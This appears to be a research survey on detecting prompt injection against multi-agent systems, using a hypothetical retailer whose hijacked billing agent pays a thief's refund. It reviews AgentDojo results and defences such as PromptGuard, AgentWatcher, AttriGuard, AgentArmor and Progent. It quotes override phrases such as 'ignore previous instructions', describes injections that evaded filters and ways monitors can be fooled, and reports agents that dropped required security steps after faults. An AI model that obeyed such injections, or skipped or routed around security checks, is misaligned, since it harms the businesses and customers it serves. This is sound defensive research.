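After one alert, the billing agent's risk is 7%. Halting it would cost $6,000 and prevent an expected $3,500 of damage, so the retailer does better to hold large refunds, which would cost $400 and prevent $2,100. Halting becomes the better choice when the risk exceeds 28%. After the second alert the risk is 47%, and halting has a net benefit of about $17,500, compared with $13,700 for the hold. If the risk is below 1.3%, as it is when the coordinator's detector raises no alert, the retailer should do neither.

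Waiting for more evidence is another possible response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector pointless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting makes more sense for a database lookup, which the agent can repeat, than for a bank transfer. A short hold on the transfer gives the second detector time to report.

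Responses also interact, so picking the best ones individually can miss a better combination. Poolsappasit and colleagues tested 13 security measures on a model network, using invented costs. With a budget of 200 units, the four measures that ranked highest individually gave an expected gain of 2,674. Replacing the fourth with two lower-ranked measures raised the gain to 2,809 and cost 11 units less. In the same network with no measures in place, two detected incidents changed an expected gain of 622 to a loss of 398, which is a good reason to recalculate after an alert.

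### When the error spreads

Automatically propagating an alert to neighbouring agents can stop healthy ones. Suppose the retailer ignores the probabilities and suspends every agent connected to a flagged one. With 19 alerts a day at the support agent, this rule would suspend the billing agent 19 times a day. Ten of those alerts are false, and the nine real attacks would reach the billing agent only 15% of the time, so on average only one or two of the 19 suspensions would stop a hijacked billing agent.

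Coordinators make this worse. If 50 agents share a coordinator and each produces one false alert a month, a rule that suspends the coordinator and everything below it after any alert would stop the whole system more than once a day. An attacker could also trigger these shutdowns deliberately by sending emails full of well-known injection phrases until the retailer can't pay refunds or switches the rule off. Passing on the probability instead of the verdict limits the damage, because a 47% probability at the support agent becomes 7% at the billing agent, and the system can compare each figure with that agent's own threshold before acting.

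Double counting is harder to notice. The billing agent's jump to 47% is justified only if the two detectors make mistakes independently. But the coordinator reads text that the support agent forwarded, so if an honest customer's odd wording causes a false alert at the first detector, it may well cause one at the second. In the extreme case, both detectors run the same model on the same text and always agree, so the second alert adds no information and the billing agent's risk estimate should stay at 7%. If half of the false alerts at the support agent also set off the coordinator's detector, the correct estimate is about 16%. The retailer should then hold large refunds, whereas the 47% estimate would lead it to halt the agent.

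Poolsappasit and colleagues explicitly assume that incidents are independent, so their formula for several incidents multiplies the probabilities. But incidents in a connected network often share a cause. Loops can also cause double counting. If the coordinator raises its score because the support agent's score went up, and the support agent then raises its own because the coordinator's did, both scores can climb after a single alert. The retailer can prevent this by keeping the original alerts, each with a record of the text that triggered it, and recalculating every estimate from them.

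### Where the passing rates would come from

Researchers have rarely measured the chance that a hijack passes from one agent to another, and the results above depend heavily on it. For ordinary software, CVSS at least offers a public score for each known flaw. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) built attack graphs for two multi-agent applications, one of them an email responder with an agent that delegates work to the others. For attacks on language models, they had to start their own database, which held 44 records drawn from three papers and their own tests.

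Those records mostly give the success rate of an attack on a single model, not the chance that a hijacked agent persuades the next one. Gandhi and colleagues also multiply success rates by the number of connections an agent has. The result can rank agents by risk, but it isn't a probability, so the retailer can't compare it with a cost.

The invented 30% may be far too low. In a laboratory test in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model carried out a malicious request when another agent made it. If both passing rates were 100%, one alert at the support agent would put the billing agent's estimated risk at 47%, and the retailer should halt the billing agent immediately. If both were 5%, the estimate would be 0.1%, and the retailer should do nothing. The retailer could narrow this range by planting harmless test instructions in emails and counting how many reach the refund tool, though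 the count would apply only to similar instructions and the models in use at the time.

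## Experiments with detectors that judge what an agent reads and reasons

The error rates for the retailer's two detectors were invented. To measure how well real detectors work, researchers plant instructions in the text that a test agent reads, then count how often the agent obeys them with and without a detector running. Most researchers use the same set of simulated tasks, AgentDojo.

### AgentDojo

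Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts 96 user tasks and 944 attack cases in AgentDojo. Each attack case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. In an example from *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the user asks the agent to find and pay an electricity bill, and a planted message tells the agent to send money to a different account first.

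The attacker's goal changes from case to case, but the wording around it comes from a few fixed templates. AgentDojo's default template presents the goal as an important message from the user. Another adds the exact tool calls the agent should make, and a third tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions.

Researchers usually report two scores. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal, which AgentDojo checks automatically. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, usually measured with no attack present. AgentDojo's check on attacks is strict and can miss partial successes, such as a transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. When *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counted partial successes, the attack success rate against one small model in the banking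 tasks rose from 34% to 48%.

### Scoring the incoming text

The simplest detector is a text classifier. When a tool returns a web page or an email, the classifier scores the text. If the score is above a threshold, software drops the text before the agent's model receives it. The developer sets the threshold by running harmless text through the classifier and choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms.

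*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptGuard 2, a classifier in an open-source set of defences that Meta uses in production. Its two versions have 86 million and 22 million parameters, which is tiny for language models. On a private English test set that shared no datasets with the training data, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The larger version took 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens, and the smaller one took 19.

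The older PromptGuard caught only 21.2% of attacks at the same false positive rate, even though it scored slightly higher than the larger new model at ranking attacks above harmless text (0.987 against 0.98). This is a good reason to ask vendors for the detection rate at a stated false positive rate instead of the ranking score.

The 97.5% figure covers only explicit tricks, such as "ignore previous instructions" or text that imitates the system's own formatting. Chennabasappa et al. deliberately limited the classifier to these because they are repetitive and easy to recognise. He et al. describe an attack paragraph that presented the export of all Slack messages to an outside website as a routine step when a new colleague joins. It got past PromptArmor, a filter that uses a full language model.

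Classifiers also do worse inside an agent than on separate texts. Wang, Zou and colleagues ran PromptGuard on AgentDojo (apparently the older version, since they cite Meta's 2024 release). Attack success fell from 22% to 13%, but utility also fell, from 73% to 40%. One likely cause is that false alarms add up over a task. If each harmless text has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an agent that reads 20 of them has an 18% chance of losing at least one. PIGuard, a classifier designed to reduce such false alarms, did much better, with 6% attack success and 71% utility.

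### Comparing the agent's reasoning with the user's goal

LlamaFirewall has a second detector, AlignmentCheck, for attacks that the classifier misses. AlignmentCheck prompts a larger language model with the agent's written reasoning and a few worked examples to check whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. If the model finds that it isn't, LlamaFirewall halts the agent.

Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent whose user wants a five-day beach trip for under $2,000. A review site contains hidden instructions to summarise the user's chat history and send it to a web address. If PromptGuard misses them, AlignmentCheck should raise an alarm when the agent switches from planning the trip to summarising the chat, before it sends anything. AlignmentCheck depends less on the wording of the injection because it looks for a change of goal.

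They call AlignmentCheck experimental. It relies on the agent's reasoning to reveal what the agent is about to do, and on the second model to notice. Jia and colleagues tested both conditions with their own monitors and found that neither always held.

### Tracing an action to the text behind it

An agent may have read thousands of words before it proposes a payment, and perhaps only one sentence of them is malicious. AgentWatcher tries to find the text that led to the action and examines only that:

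1. The agent proposes an action. A separate model, Llama-3.1-8B by default, processes the user's task, everything the agent has read, and the proposed action.
2. The software takes the model's attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much each earlier token contributes to a later one. For each token i that the agent read, it averages the weights linking that token to the action. Call this average A(i).
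3. It slides a window of ten tokens across the text and gives each position a score:

```
S(i) = (A(i) + A(i+1) + ... + A(i+9)) / 10
```

4. It keeps the highest-scoring window with 150 tokens before it and 50 after, then repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap.
5. A monitor model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-3-4B, receives the passages, the user's task, the action and a list of written rules. It reasons briefly, answers yes or no, and quotes any injection it finds.

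Wang, Zou and colleagues tested this on 200 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The attack success rate fell from 22% to 1% under the default template and to 0% when the template also named the tools. Utility fell from 73% to 71%. The results were similar with six other agent models. Each check took 8.2 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, so they recommend running it only before risky actions.

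The paper's comparison suggests that tracing contributes little to accuracy. When the monitor received all the text instead of three passages, attack success on AgentDojo was still 1% and utility was 70%. Tracing helped more in a test on completing long pieces of code, where it lowered attack success from 10% to 3%, but in a test on summarising long government reports, attack success was 6% with or without it. The monitor and its rules seem to account for most of the accuracy, though checking shorter passages does take less computation.

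The rules are also a weak point. One exempts content from a source that the user's task specifies. For example, if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions in that email don't count as an injection. Taken literally, this rule would exempt the thief's $480 request, since the support agent's task is to handle that customer's email. But without some such rule, the monitor would block a lot of legitimate work. Wang, Zou and colleagues report a false alarm of this kind in a task to buy a pencil set. The agent had also read an email in which Alice asked for a light bulb and offered her account password to pay for it. The monitor flagged the email, although the agent was only entering a security code for the pencils.

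### Running the agent a second time

Another way to find out what caused an action is to change the agent's input and see whether the action changes. After the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard leaves the user's request unchanged and has a language model rewrite everything the agent has received from tools, keeping the facts but removing the pressure to act. The model turns structured data into plain sentences, "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent", and "Payment to A is required" into a claim that the payment is relevant.

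The same agent then chooses its next step again, using the rewritten text. AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, because otherwise the two runs could differ for harmless reasons. If the second run doesn't call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call and tells the agent to return to the user's task. If the two calls are identical, the original goes ahead. If the tool matches but the details differ, another language model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.

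He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text:

```
control effect = log P(call | original text) − log P(call | rewritten text)
```

If the agent would make a call 90% of the time with the original text and 3% with the rewritten text, the probability has fallen by a factor of 30, which suggests that the agent was following a command in the text. Providers of commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard relies on only one repeat run. If a harmless call would reappear 95% of the time, AttriGuard would block it one time in 20.

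He et al. tested AttriGuard with four agent models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. No attack succeeded under any of four fixed attack templates, utility fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. They left out 62 of the 944 attack cases, some because the attack needed no tool call and others because the user had let outside text fully determine the action. With an instruction such as "Complete the to-do list in this file", anyone who can edit the file can control the agent, and AttriGuard doesn't try to prevent that.

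MELON, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, does the reverse by keeping the outside text and masking the user's request. If the agent still proposes the same call, the text probably caused it, and MELON treats the call as an attack. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, MELON made a GPT-4o-mini agent take 1.9 times as long and use 2.1 times as many input tokens.

The survey's tests used AgentPI, a new set of context-dependent tasks. MELON stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent switch to a different tool. It did little against text that changed an account number the agent had to copy, supplied false facts for an if-then decision, or distorted a calculation, probably because such text contains no instruction of its own. With the request masked, the agent has no payment to make, so the second run never produces a matching call. Progent, which checks tool calls against written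 permissions, failed on the same three kinds of attack.

### What the scores say about a real workload

The attack success and utility figures in all but the last row of this table come from Wang, Zou and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the agent and AgentDojo's default template throughout. They also measured AgentWatcher's delay. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured PromptGuard's delay, using version 2. The last row comes from He and colleagues.

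| Detector | Attack success | Utility | Delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 73% | none |
| PromptGuard | 13% | 40% | 0.02 to 0.09 s per 512 tokens (version 2) |
| PIGuard | 6% | 71% | not given |
| AgentWatcher | 1% | 71% | 8.2 s per check |
| AttriGuard (four other agents) | 0% | about 3% lower | about 2 times the tokens |

AttriGuard's 0% and AgentWatcher's 1% don't show which is better, because the two were tested on different agents and cases. Their overheads are also reported in different units. MELON isn't in the table because AgentPI's tasks are too different from AgentDojo's.

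Attack success can't be converted into a detection rate either. Without a detector, 78% of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini failed. AgentWatcher stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but we can't tell from the attack success rate how many of the other attacks it flagged. Utility is only a rough guide to the false positive rate, because a false alarm doesn't lower utility if the agent would have failed the task anyway or finds another way to finish it.

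Even the good utility figures are a problem for the retailer. A fall from 73% to 71% means that about 1 in 37 tasks the agent used to complete now fails. If that rate held across 100,000 sessions a day, the detector would disrupt about 2,700 of them to stop at most 10 attacks. The estimate is rough, since the two-point drop is only four of 200 cases, but it supports running the detector only before refunds.

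### When an agent decides to follow an injection

A detector that examines text as it arrives can use only what is in the agent's context at that point. Jia and colleagues asked how much of the outcome is already determined by then. They replayed AgentDojo runs exactly up to the point where the agent first received the injection, then let the agent continue eight times without written reasoning and four times with it. Since the continuations share the same starting point, any difference between them must arise after the agent has read the injection.

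Let p be the chance that the agent obeys from a given starting point, and y the average of p over all starting points. The share of the variation that is fixed at reading time is:

```
V = (variance of p between starting points) / (y × (1 − y))
```

If the agent obeys 98% of the time from half of the starting points and 2% of the time from the rest, V is 0.92, and the injected text and its context together nearly determine whether the agent obeys. If the figures are 90% and 10%, V falls to 0.64.

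Those examples are close to the actual results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with or without written reasoning. Over 518 starting points, V was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it (the 95% interval for the drop is 0.22 to 0.38). The share of starting points from which the agent sometimes obeyed and sometimes didn't rose from 7% without reasoning to 28% with it. Changing only the randomness settings had almost no effect on V, so the reasoning seems to have caused the drop.

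Jia and colleagues found that 62% of the variation was still fixed when the agent read the injection, so their conclusion that a reasoning agent decides while reasoning, not while reading, is a little too strong. The effect also depended on the attack. In the banking tasks, V fell by 0.25 when the injection posed as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when it told the agent to ignore previous instructions, a drop small enough to be chance. The agent reasoned for about as long in both cases. Perhaps an apparent second request from the user gives the agent something to weigh up and a crude override doesn't, but they haven't tested this explanation.

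Results for other models varied a lot. Reasoning lowered V from 0.53 to 0.30 for Nemotron-Nano-8B, but the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash was too small to rule out chance. For SmolLM3-3B, V was 0.25 in both modes, so the outcome wasn't settled at reading time even without reasoning. Reasoning didn't reliably make agents safer. It cut attack success against Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32% but raised it from 6% to 51% for Nemotron and from 62% to 80% for Gemini.

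Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning off at several points and sampled four continuations from each to see when the decision forms. In the banking tasks, 66% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's decisions was already fixed when it read the injection. This rose to 78% after 30% of the reasoning, 84% after half and 87% after 70%. The decision therefore forms gradually, and a monitor that reads the reasoning has some chance of acting before the agent does.

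### Where to place the detector

Whether a monitor can use that chance depends on the model behind it. Jia and colleagues measured how well each monitor could distinguish runs where the agent obeyed the injected instruction from runs with the same starting point where it didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In the banking tasks, 30% of the way through the reasoning, the best achievable score was about 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.50 and DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning scored 0.53, while GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning scored between 0.67 and 0.74. The test was easier than real deployment because the prompt told every monitor what the injected instruction was, which a deployed monitor would have to work out for itself.

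Some of an agent's decisions don't show in its reasoning. In one banking run, the injection told the agent to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, and had written nothing about a password. The agent then changed the password in that run and in all four continuations. Every monitor that read the reasoning rated the risk near zero.

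Jia and colleagues got better results by sampling four continuations and asking GPT-5 whether the resulting tool calls followed a planted instruction. The method scored within 0.01 to 0.04 of the best achievable score without GPT-5 being given the injection in advance. However, each check requires four extra runs of the agent, and looking more than one turn ahead requires a safe copy of its environment. They added this method and the stronger monitors after seeing their first results, so both need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

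Judging the agent's proposed tool call was the most accurate option, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 for GPT-5 and Claude. Jia and colleagues object that this leaves no time to intervene. That seems a minor drawback for an inline check, since the software can hold a refund for several seconds while a model examines it. Early warning is more valuable when the check runs offline, or when the operator wants to remind the agent of its task before it commits to the wrong task.

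Text classifiers are still useful. When the agent reads a text, a detector has limited information for predicting whether the agent will obey an injection, but a classifier that detects the injection can remove it without making that prediction. The retailer could reasonably run a lightweight classifier on all incoming text and a slower, stronger check on every proposed refund, and spend less effort on monitoring the agent's reasoning in between.

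### How often to repeat a test

When the agent's decision varies from run to run, a single test run can mislabel a case. For most of the models, two runs of the same case gave the same result 90% to 99% of the time without reasoning, but only 65% to 94% of the time with reasoning. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, finding the more likely outcome of a case with 90% confidence took 1 run in the workspace tasks, 3 in banking, 7 in Slack and 11 in travel. For Nemotron, it took 17 runs in banking.

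Averages over many cases are steadier. The overall attack success rate typically varied by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between sets of runs. That variation is small enough to tell 22% from 1%, but too large to rank two detectors a couple of points apart. In the travel tasks, reasoning lowered attack success by 4.6 points, and a comparison based on one run per case would get the direction wrong 14% of the time. Four to eight runs per case, the numbers Jia and colleagues used, would be a sensible start. If the runs mostly agree, the tester can use fewer.

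### What a fixed set of attacks can show

A fixed set of test cases lets researchers compare detectors and repeat the comparison later. The results are most informative when a detector fails. Attackers can easily copy AgentDojo's templates, so a detector that misses them isn't ready for use. The tested version of PromptGuard would be unsuitable for most agents because its utility was 40%.

Good scores are harder to interpret. With no successes in 882 independent cases, the true success rate would probably be below 0.4%. But AttriGuard's 882 cases reuse the same few templates, so they are much closer to four independent attacks than to 882. In tests by He and colleagues, many defences stopped nearly everything that began with "ignore previous instructions" but offered little protection when the injection looked like part of a routine workflow. When they used a program to optimise attacks against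 AttriGuard, 6.6% succeeded on Gemini 2.5.

The user tasks in a test set can also inflate a detector's score. Wang and colleagues reviewed five common test sets, including AgentDojo, and found that the user's request alone usually determines what the agent should do, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore whatever it reads. The layout of the prompt also affects results. When Jia and colleagues moved the tool descriptions to follow the newest tool output, attack success in the banking tasks fell from 48% to 29% without a detector.

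Fixed attacks also become less effective as models improve. When Jia and colleagues tried AgentDojo's default attack on DeepSeek-v4-flash, the model followed the attack's instructions in 1 of 120 runs. If an agent resists attacks this often, a detector that never raises an alarm would score about as well as a perfect one.

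## Experiments with detectors that check actions and data flows

A detector can check what the agent is about to do and which data led it there, regardless of how an instruction is worded. Such checks don't need examples of earlier attacks. If the shop rules that a stranger's email may never set the amount of a refund, the rule applies to every such email, including new kinds of attack. But someone has to label the shop's data correctly and write good rules. When these systems failed in experiments, the cause was often a missing or overly strict rule.

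### How AgentArmor turns a trace into a graph

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArmor*, describe a system from the technology company ByteDance that analyses an agent's trace as if it were a computer program. Programmers have long used graphs to follow how a value moves through a program and what determines whether a given line runs. AgentArmor builds a similar graph as the agent works and checks it before each tool call:

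1. The software splits the trace into nodes. The developer's instructions, the user's request and each tool result are separate nodes. A tool call becomes several nodes, one for the choice of tool and one for each parameter.
2. A language model reads everything the agent has received, along with any written reasoning. It lists which earlier texts led to the choice of tool and which ones supplied each parameter. Each link becomes an arrow in the graph.
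3. A registry of tools adds effects that the trace leaves out. For example, a command that copies a code repository also creates a folder, which a later command might read.
4. Each node receives two labels, both low, medium or high. Integrity is how far the system trusts the data, and confidentiality is how secret the data is. The registry supplies labels for known sources, such as high integrity for the user's request and low integrity for incoming email. Other nodes inherit their labels along the arrows. A node with several sources takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them.
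5. AgentArmor compares the labels with its rules and aborts the call if it finds a violation. Secret data may not flow to a less secret destination, and untrusted data may not flow into a node that requires trusted data. A tool can also have rules of its own.

Splitting the call into parts matters because the parts often come from different sources. If a user asks an agent to email a reminder to everyone at yesterday's meeting, the choice of tool comes from the user, but the addresses come from a calendar.

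In AgentArmor's second step, a model judges which texts influenced what the agent wrote, though it may be wrong. AgentArmor therefore doesn't have to treat everything the agent writes after reading the supplier's price list as confidential, and the agent can still send a reply about Tuesday's delivery.

### The $480 refund as a graph

Suppose the graph covers all three of the shop's agents, and the billing agent is about to call the refund tool. The table compares the thief's refund with an honest one, in which the support agent looked up the price and the original card.

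| Part of the call | Thief's refund | Honest refund |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the refund tool | customer's email, low integrity | customer's email, low integrity |
| Order number | customer's email, low | customer's email, low |
| Amount | customer's email, low | order database, high |
| Account | customer's email, low | payment record, high |

A rule requiring high integrity for the amount and the account rejects the thief's call and allows the honest one. The rule can't also cover the other two parts, the refund request and the order number, because those normally come from the customer and the shop could then never pay a refund that a customer had asked for.

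The result also depends on which arrows the model draws. An honest customer may write "please refund my $40", so the amount appears in both the email and the database. If the model lists only the database as the amount's source, the refund goes through. If it lists both, the lower label applies and AgentArmor blocks the refund.

Labels can also get lost between agents. If the graph covers only the billing agent, it begins with the coordinator's task, and a shop that labels messages from its own agents as trusted would give the $480 high integrity and pay it. Messages between agents would have to include the labels. AgentDojo doesn't test this because a single agent handles each of its tasks. Even a perfect graph would allow a $40 refund for a parcel that wasn't really empty, since the amount and the card come from the shop's own records.

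### What AgentArmor stopped

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo and compared it with Progent and CaMeL. CaMeL has a model turn the user's request into a program and controls how data may flow through that program.

| System | Attack success | Utility | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% | not given |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% | 20.9 s |
| Progent | 2% | 64% | 11.2 s |
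| CaMeL | 0% | 48% | 46.7 s |

CaMeL's strict control of data flow stopped every attack but also prevented the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could complete without a defense. AgentArmor was slightly less secure, but the agent could still complete nearly all the tasks it could complete without a defense. Building the graph took 70% of AgentArmor's running time and about 13,600 tokens, because a language model has to infer the arrows. Applying the labels and rules took about a second.

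The false positive rate depended heavily on the agent's model. Across nine attack templates, it was 2% with GPT-4o and 8% with GPT-4o-mini, which reached 19% on one template. The rates vary with the template, so the "harmless" cases apparently include runs in which the agent read an injection and ignored it. The drop in utility is therefore a better measure of the effect on ordinary traffic. A one-point drop from 73% means that about 1 in 73 tasks that would have succeeded now fails. At that rate, the retailer would have roughly 1,400 more failures a day if all 100,000 of its daily sessions would otherwise succeed.

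AgentArmor did worst against AgentDojo's simplest attack, which just states the instruction. With GPT-4o, it caught only 40% of the attempts that would have worked, though the attack rarely succeeded anyway (4% of the time without AgentArmor and 2% with it). The trouble came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, such as a landlord's notices. Because the user did authorise the agent to obey the file, the operator has to choose whether AgentArmor accepts such delegation, which preserved more legitimate work, or refuses it, which stopped more attacks.

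AgentArmor's developers also claim that it holds up against attacks designed to evade it and attacks nobody has seen before, which seems too strong. The labels and rules don't depend on the attacker's wording, but the model that draws the arrows reads the attacker's text. An email that led this model to trace the $480 to the order database would get past the rule. The developers list the model's reasoning as a possible way to bypass the system.

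### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Many rules need no graph. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In plain notation, the shop could write:

```
trigger:    the billing agent is about to call the refund tool
condition:  the amount exceeds the order's value,
            or the account is not the original card
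response:   ask a person to approve
```

Other possible responses are to stop the task, run a prepared action, or send the problem back to the agent's model so that it can choose another step. Checking a condition took about 3 milliseconds in coding runs that lasted 25 seconds on average. This is far less time than AgentArmor's graph takes, although a rule that requires approval also takes up a person's time.

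Wang, Poskitt and Sun first wrote rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in their test sets. Their results are therefore better evidence that the rule language can express useful rules than that the rules would catch risks they weren't written for. The tests also contained no planted instructions, because the danger came from the user's own request.

In the coding test, the researchers gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%, by the paper's counts. The paper reports a figure of over 90%, which seems to exclude two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the intended flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

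The rules did better with a simulated household robot. They stopped every hazardous task in all ten categories, including breakages, where the robot had carried out 79% of the dangerous requests before the rules were added. With the rules, the robot completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%.

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1 model write them, using a tenth of the coding and robot cases as examples. On the remaining coding cases, the model's rules caught 87% of the risky programs. Some of its rules were too narrow or too broad. Its rule for protecting critical configuration files covered only the files named in the examples, and its rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. In eight driving scenarios, rules adopted from earlier work prevented every traffic violation, while the model's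 rules prevented five.

At the shop, a rule that was too narrow might block only the account number from the last theft, and one that was too broad might block all refunds. A person could spot either mistake by reading the rule, which is an advantage over a classifier, but only if someone reads the rules before they take effect.

### Permissions that change during a task

A fixed rule has to suit every task an agent might do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write a new list of permissions for each task and revise it as the agent learns more. Each permission names a tool and the parameters it may receive, and Progent blocks any call the list doesn't allow.

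In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model then proposes permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this instruction fools the model as well as the agent, the model will propose permission to send email.

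Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new list with the old one, so it doesn't rely on the model to recognise the attack. If the new list only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. If it adds any, the change waits for approval. Progent therefore applies the restriction to one Slack name at once and holds the permission to send email for approval.

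*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which seems to describe an earlier version of Progent, warns that malicious tool results could lead the model to loosen the permissions. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but the protection now depends on the approver. An operator can set Progent to ask a person, refuse every added permission or approve every one. With the last setting, malicious tool results could again loosen the permissions. The paper also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an injection from making the agent give its user a false summary.

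Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the other set, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that Progent preserved utility and that only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The share of sessions that need approval could be much larger, because a session can involve several updates. If each session involved five updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of sessions would have to wait, or 27,000 a day at the retailer.

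Other researchers found that Progent reduced utility more. In ByteDance's comparison, utility fell from 73% to 64%. The survey by Wang and colleagues measured utility below 30% on AgentPI's context-dependent tasks. Progent cut the agent's running time to 79% of the usual, because it often refused early and ended the task. Both tests may have used a version without the solver, and the approval setting probably matters a great deal. Still, a permission list based on the user's request will often lack permissions the agent needs when the request doesn't determine what the agent must do.

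### Monitoring through the operating system

AgentArmor, AgentSpec and Progent all work mainly from tool calls, but a single call can trigger many actions. When an agent runs a script, the trace records the command and whatever the script prints. AgentSpec can search the script's code for a deletion command, but a program can delete a file in many ways. AgentArmor relies on its registry's description of each tool and offers no protection if the tool does something else.

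The operating system can supply a fuller record. A program normally has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start another program, open a file or connect to another computer. A monitor at that level can log these requests regardless of how the tool is described. Suppose someone has tampered with the shop's parcel-tracking tool. The agent's trace contains only a question about a parcel and an ordinary answer, but the kernel's log shows that the tool opened the file holding the billing agent's key and then connected to an unfamiliar address.

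Legitimate tools also read keys and open connections, so the monitor needs to link these events to the agent's task. For example, looking up a parcel doesn't require reading the billing key. To make the link, the monitor can record which process started each new process, follow that chain back to the agent, and match the times of the events with the agent's tool calls.

This kind of monitoring can miss the details of an action. If the billing agent pays refunds through an outside payment company, the local kernel may record only an encrypted connection, without the amount or the account. A person or model also has to decide which events fit which task, so writing good rules remains a problem.

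### What agents do after a failure or a refusal

An agent whose call is blocked usually receives an error and looks for another way to finish the task, which may be less secure. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with twelve tasks that each required a security step. The agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a document before uploading it, or validate its access before querying a database.

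In 756 runs with seven language models, the researchers sometimes made the security step fail and sometimes caused random faults. When they targeted the security step, the agent dropped the protection after the fault in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so anyone who checked only the result would have missed the problem.

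Agents skipped the protection in a third of normal runs (84 of 251), even though there was no fault. Results also varied widely by model. When the security step failed, DeepSeek Flash preserved the protection in all 36 of its runs, while GPT-4.1 mini worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36.

Better error messages didn't reliably help. In a second experiment with 1,296 runs, some agents could check signed evidence of whether the security step had succeeded. In 68 runs, the agent learned from a valid check that the protection was missing and went ahead anyway.

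An attacker could exploit this without planting any text, for example by using up the quota of a scanning service they share with the agent so that the scan fails.

Ma and colleagues then built a gate, Argus, that checks the effect of an action rather than the route the agent took. It allows an upload only with valid evidence of a scan and an authorisation for that exact file and destination, whichever tool the agent uses. They compared three set-ups in 864 runs: no gate, a gate that only blocks actions, and one that also lists what is missing and how the agent could proceed. All 97 cases of lost protection occurred without a gate. They note that a gate covering every route should prevent all such losses, so the result mainly confirms that they built it correctly.

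Task completion is the more informative result, because a security team that measures only blocked attacks would miss how the gates affected the agents' work. When the security service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of its tasks with the gate that only refused and 64% with the gate that gave guidance. Guidance raised DeepSeek Flash's completion rate from 78% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all its tasks with refusals alone, so guidance could improve its results only slightly.

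These agents had no unguarded route left, but a real company may have several. If the shop caps refunds but not gift cards, an agent that can't refund $480 might send a $480 gift card instead. The runs without a gate suggest that some agents would do this even if the refusal explained why. The cap should cover every tool that gives a customer money or credit.

Permissions can also change during a task, for example if the shop restricts an agent after a detection. Ma and colleagues tested this with 112 scripted operations, including payments, whose authorisation had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm since the task began. A version of Argus that rechecked authorisation immediately before each operation rejected all of them, while a version without the recheck rejected none.

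## Experiments with attacks the detector has not seen

AgentDojo's attack templates are public, so anyone building a detector can study them before the test. The thief's next email to the shop gives no such chance to prepare. It could be new in four ways:

- New wording. The hidden request for $480 now reads like a routine note from the accounts department.
- A new route into the agent. The request arrives on the courier's tracking page instead of in an email.
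- A new goal. The thief wants a list of customers' addresses, not a refund.
- A harmful sequence of ordinary steps. The thief changes the delivery address on an order, reports the parcel missing and asks for a replacement. Honest customers do all of these things.

One attack can combine several of these, and so can one test set, which makes it hard to tell what caused a miss.

### Why a random split overstates performance

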